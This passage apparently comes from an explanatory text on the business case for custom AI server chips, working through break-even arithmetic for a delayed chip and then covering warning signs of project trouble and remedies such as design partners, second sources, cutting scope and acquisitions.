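In the original example, a $1 billion programme saved $15,000 for each merchant chip it replaced, so the company had to replace about 67,000 chips to break even. Suppose the custom chip arrives a year late, and by then merchant chips do 30 per cent more work at the same price of $35,000.

The work that one of the original merchant chips did now costs $35,000 / 1.3, or about $26,900. Custom chips for the same work still cost $20,000. The saving falls to about $6,900, and the new break-even is

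N = $1 billion / $6,900 ≈ 144,000

measured in the original merchant chips. That means making about 241,000 custom chips instead of 111,000. Keeping 300 engineers for another year at $500,000 each would add $150 million and raise the break-even to about 166,000 equivalents.

The delay also removes the year in which the custom chip would have compared best with merchant chips. Suppose the company needs new capacity equal to 50,000 of the original merchant chips every year, merchant chips keep improving by 30 per cent a year, and a successor replaces the custom chip after the third year.

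| Year | Merchant cost of the same work | Saving per equivalent | Saving that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $35,000 | $15,000 | $750 million |
| 2 | $26,900 | $6,900 | $346 million |
| 3 | $20,700 | $700 | $36 million |

A chip delivered on time saves $1.13 billion, which just covers its cost, while one that misses the first year saves $382 million. Selling or installing the late chip for longer would not help, because by the fourth year merchant chips would do the same work for about $15,900.

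Even so, the company should not necessarily cancel. If it has already spent $900 million, it can't recover that money. Finishing would cost the last $100 million plus $150 million for the extra year of staff, and would save $382 million, so the company would lose less by finishing the late chip than by abandoning it. If the delay grew to two years, the remaining saving would be only $36 million, and the decision would change.

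The example leaves out the effect on services. A company that planned to use its own chips may be unable to buy enough merchant chips at short notice, and then has to delay a product or rent servers at whatever price it can get.

### Warning signs

The rate at which engineers find faults is one of the few early measures of progress. In a healthy project it rises as testing begins and then falls steadily. If a verification team is finding 40 new faults a week and that rate halves every four weeks, about 230 remain to be found. After 16 weeks the team should be finding two or three a week, with about 14 left. If it is still finding 40, nobody can honestly give a date for manufacture. But a falling rate may only mean that the tests have stopped reaching new parts of the design.

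Other signs are visible to managers who can't read a circuit diagram:

- **The requirements change after the architecture is fixed.** OpenAI's reported requests for Maia are an example. The company should ask for a new schedule with each new feature.
- **The target model doesn't run in simulation.** Microsoft avoided this with Maia 200 by simulating the work beforehand. A team that waits for real chips before trying the compiler will find its problems at the most expensive time.
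- **The date starts to describe something easier.** "In production" may replace "in service", or a small test site may stand in for a launch. The company should fix the meaning of each milestone in advance, such as a stated number of servers answering users' requests.
- **People leave verification, compilers or security faster than the company replaces them.** These groups hold knowledge that documents rarely capture in full.
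- **The models outgrow the chip's memory.** This happened to Apple's existing servers, and a chip can meet its original specification perfectly and still arrive too small.

Outsiders see very few of these signs. A buyer who depends on another company's chip can ask for test machines on a fixed date and give more weight to a missed delivery than to a revised roadmap.

### Remedies and what they give up

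Hiring more engineers late in a project often helps least, because the existing engineers have to train the new ones. Most companies in trouble reduce the work or have somebody else do it.

A **design partner** supplies experienced engineers and finished parts such as network circuits. OpenAI's small team used one, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Broadcom revealed the resulting processor, Jalapeno, during the quarter whose results it reported in September. Reuters' *Broadcom secures role as key Apple supplier with chip deal through 2031* (2026) takes the July deal as evidence that even Apple still needs Broadcom for complex custom chips.

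The customer loses part of the saving to the partner's margin and gives up some of the knowledge it would need to work alone later. It also shares the partner with competitors. Broadcom works for Google, OpenAI and Apple, and none of them can be sure its chip will get the best engineers. Apple reportedly divides up the design of its Baltra chip so that partners cannot see the whole. This protects its secrets but makes faults involving more than one part harder to trace.

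A **second source of chips** keeps the service running if the first is late. Apple used one when it rented NVIDIA GPUs in Google Cloud, and Google similarly protects its chip design work by using both Broadcom and MediaTek. But a company with a second source needs fewer of its own chips, which makes it harder to break even on them, and it has to maintain two sets of software. For a private service, it also has to do the security work twice, as Apple did for Google's machines, so it has to start preparing the second source well before its own chip is late.

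A company can **narrow the scope** by removing features, products or whole generations, but it gives up some performance or some customers. Silva's *Apple reportedly cancels M6 Pro and M6 Max* cites a Bloomberg report that Apple will skip two higher-end Mac chips and move straight to the M7 generation. A company should not cut the security features of a chip that will handle private data. Cutting support for rarely used kinds of model is safer if another processor can run them.

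Apple is reportedly considering a fourth remedy, **buying a team**. *Apple is reportedly shopping for AI chip companies* (Holt, 2026) links the search to the weakness of the M2 Ultra servers. Apple's 2008 purchase of the chip designer PA Semi for $278 million became the foundation of its own processors. PA Semi had about 150 employees, so the price was nearly $1.9 million per employee.

Apple's first processor from that work appeared in the iPad in 2010, two years later. A team bought in late 2026 might therefore contribute little to a server chip before 2028 or 2029, and Apple hopes to have the M7 Ultra by then. An acquisition would help more with the next chip, if the engineers stayed. Apple could encourage them to stay by paying them partly in shares that they receive over several years, but some may leave once they have the last of the shares, perhaps just as the chip is ready for testing.
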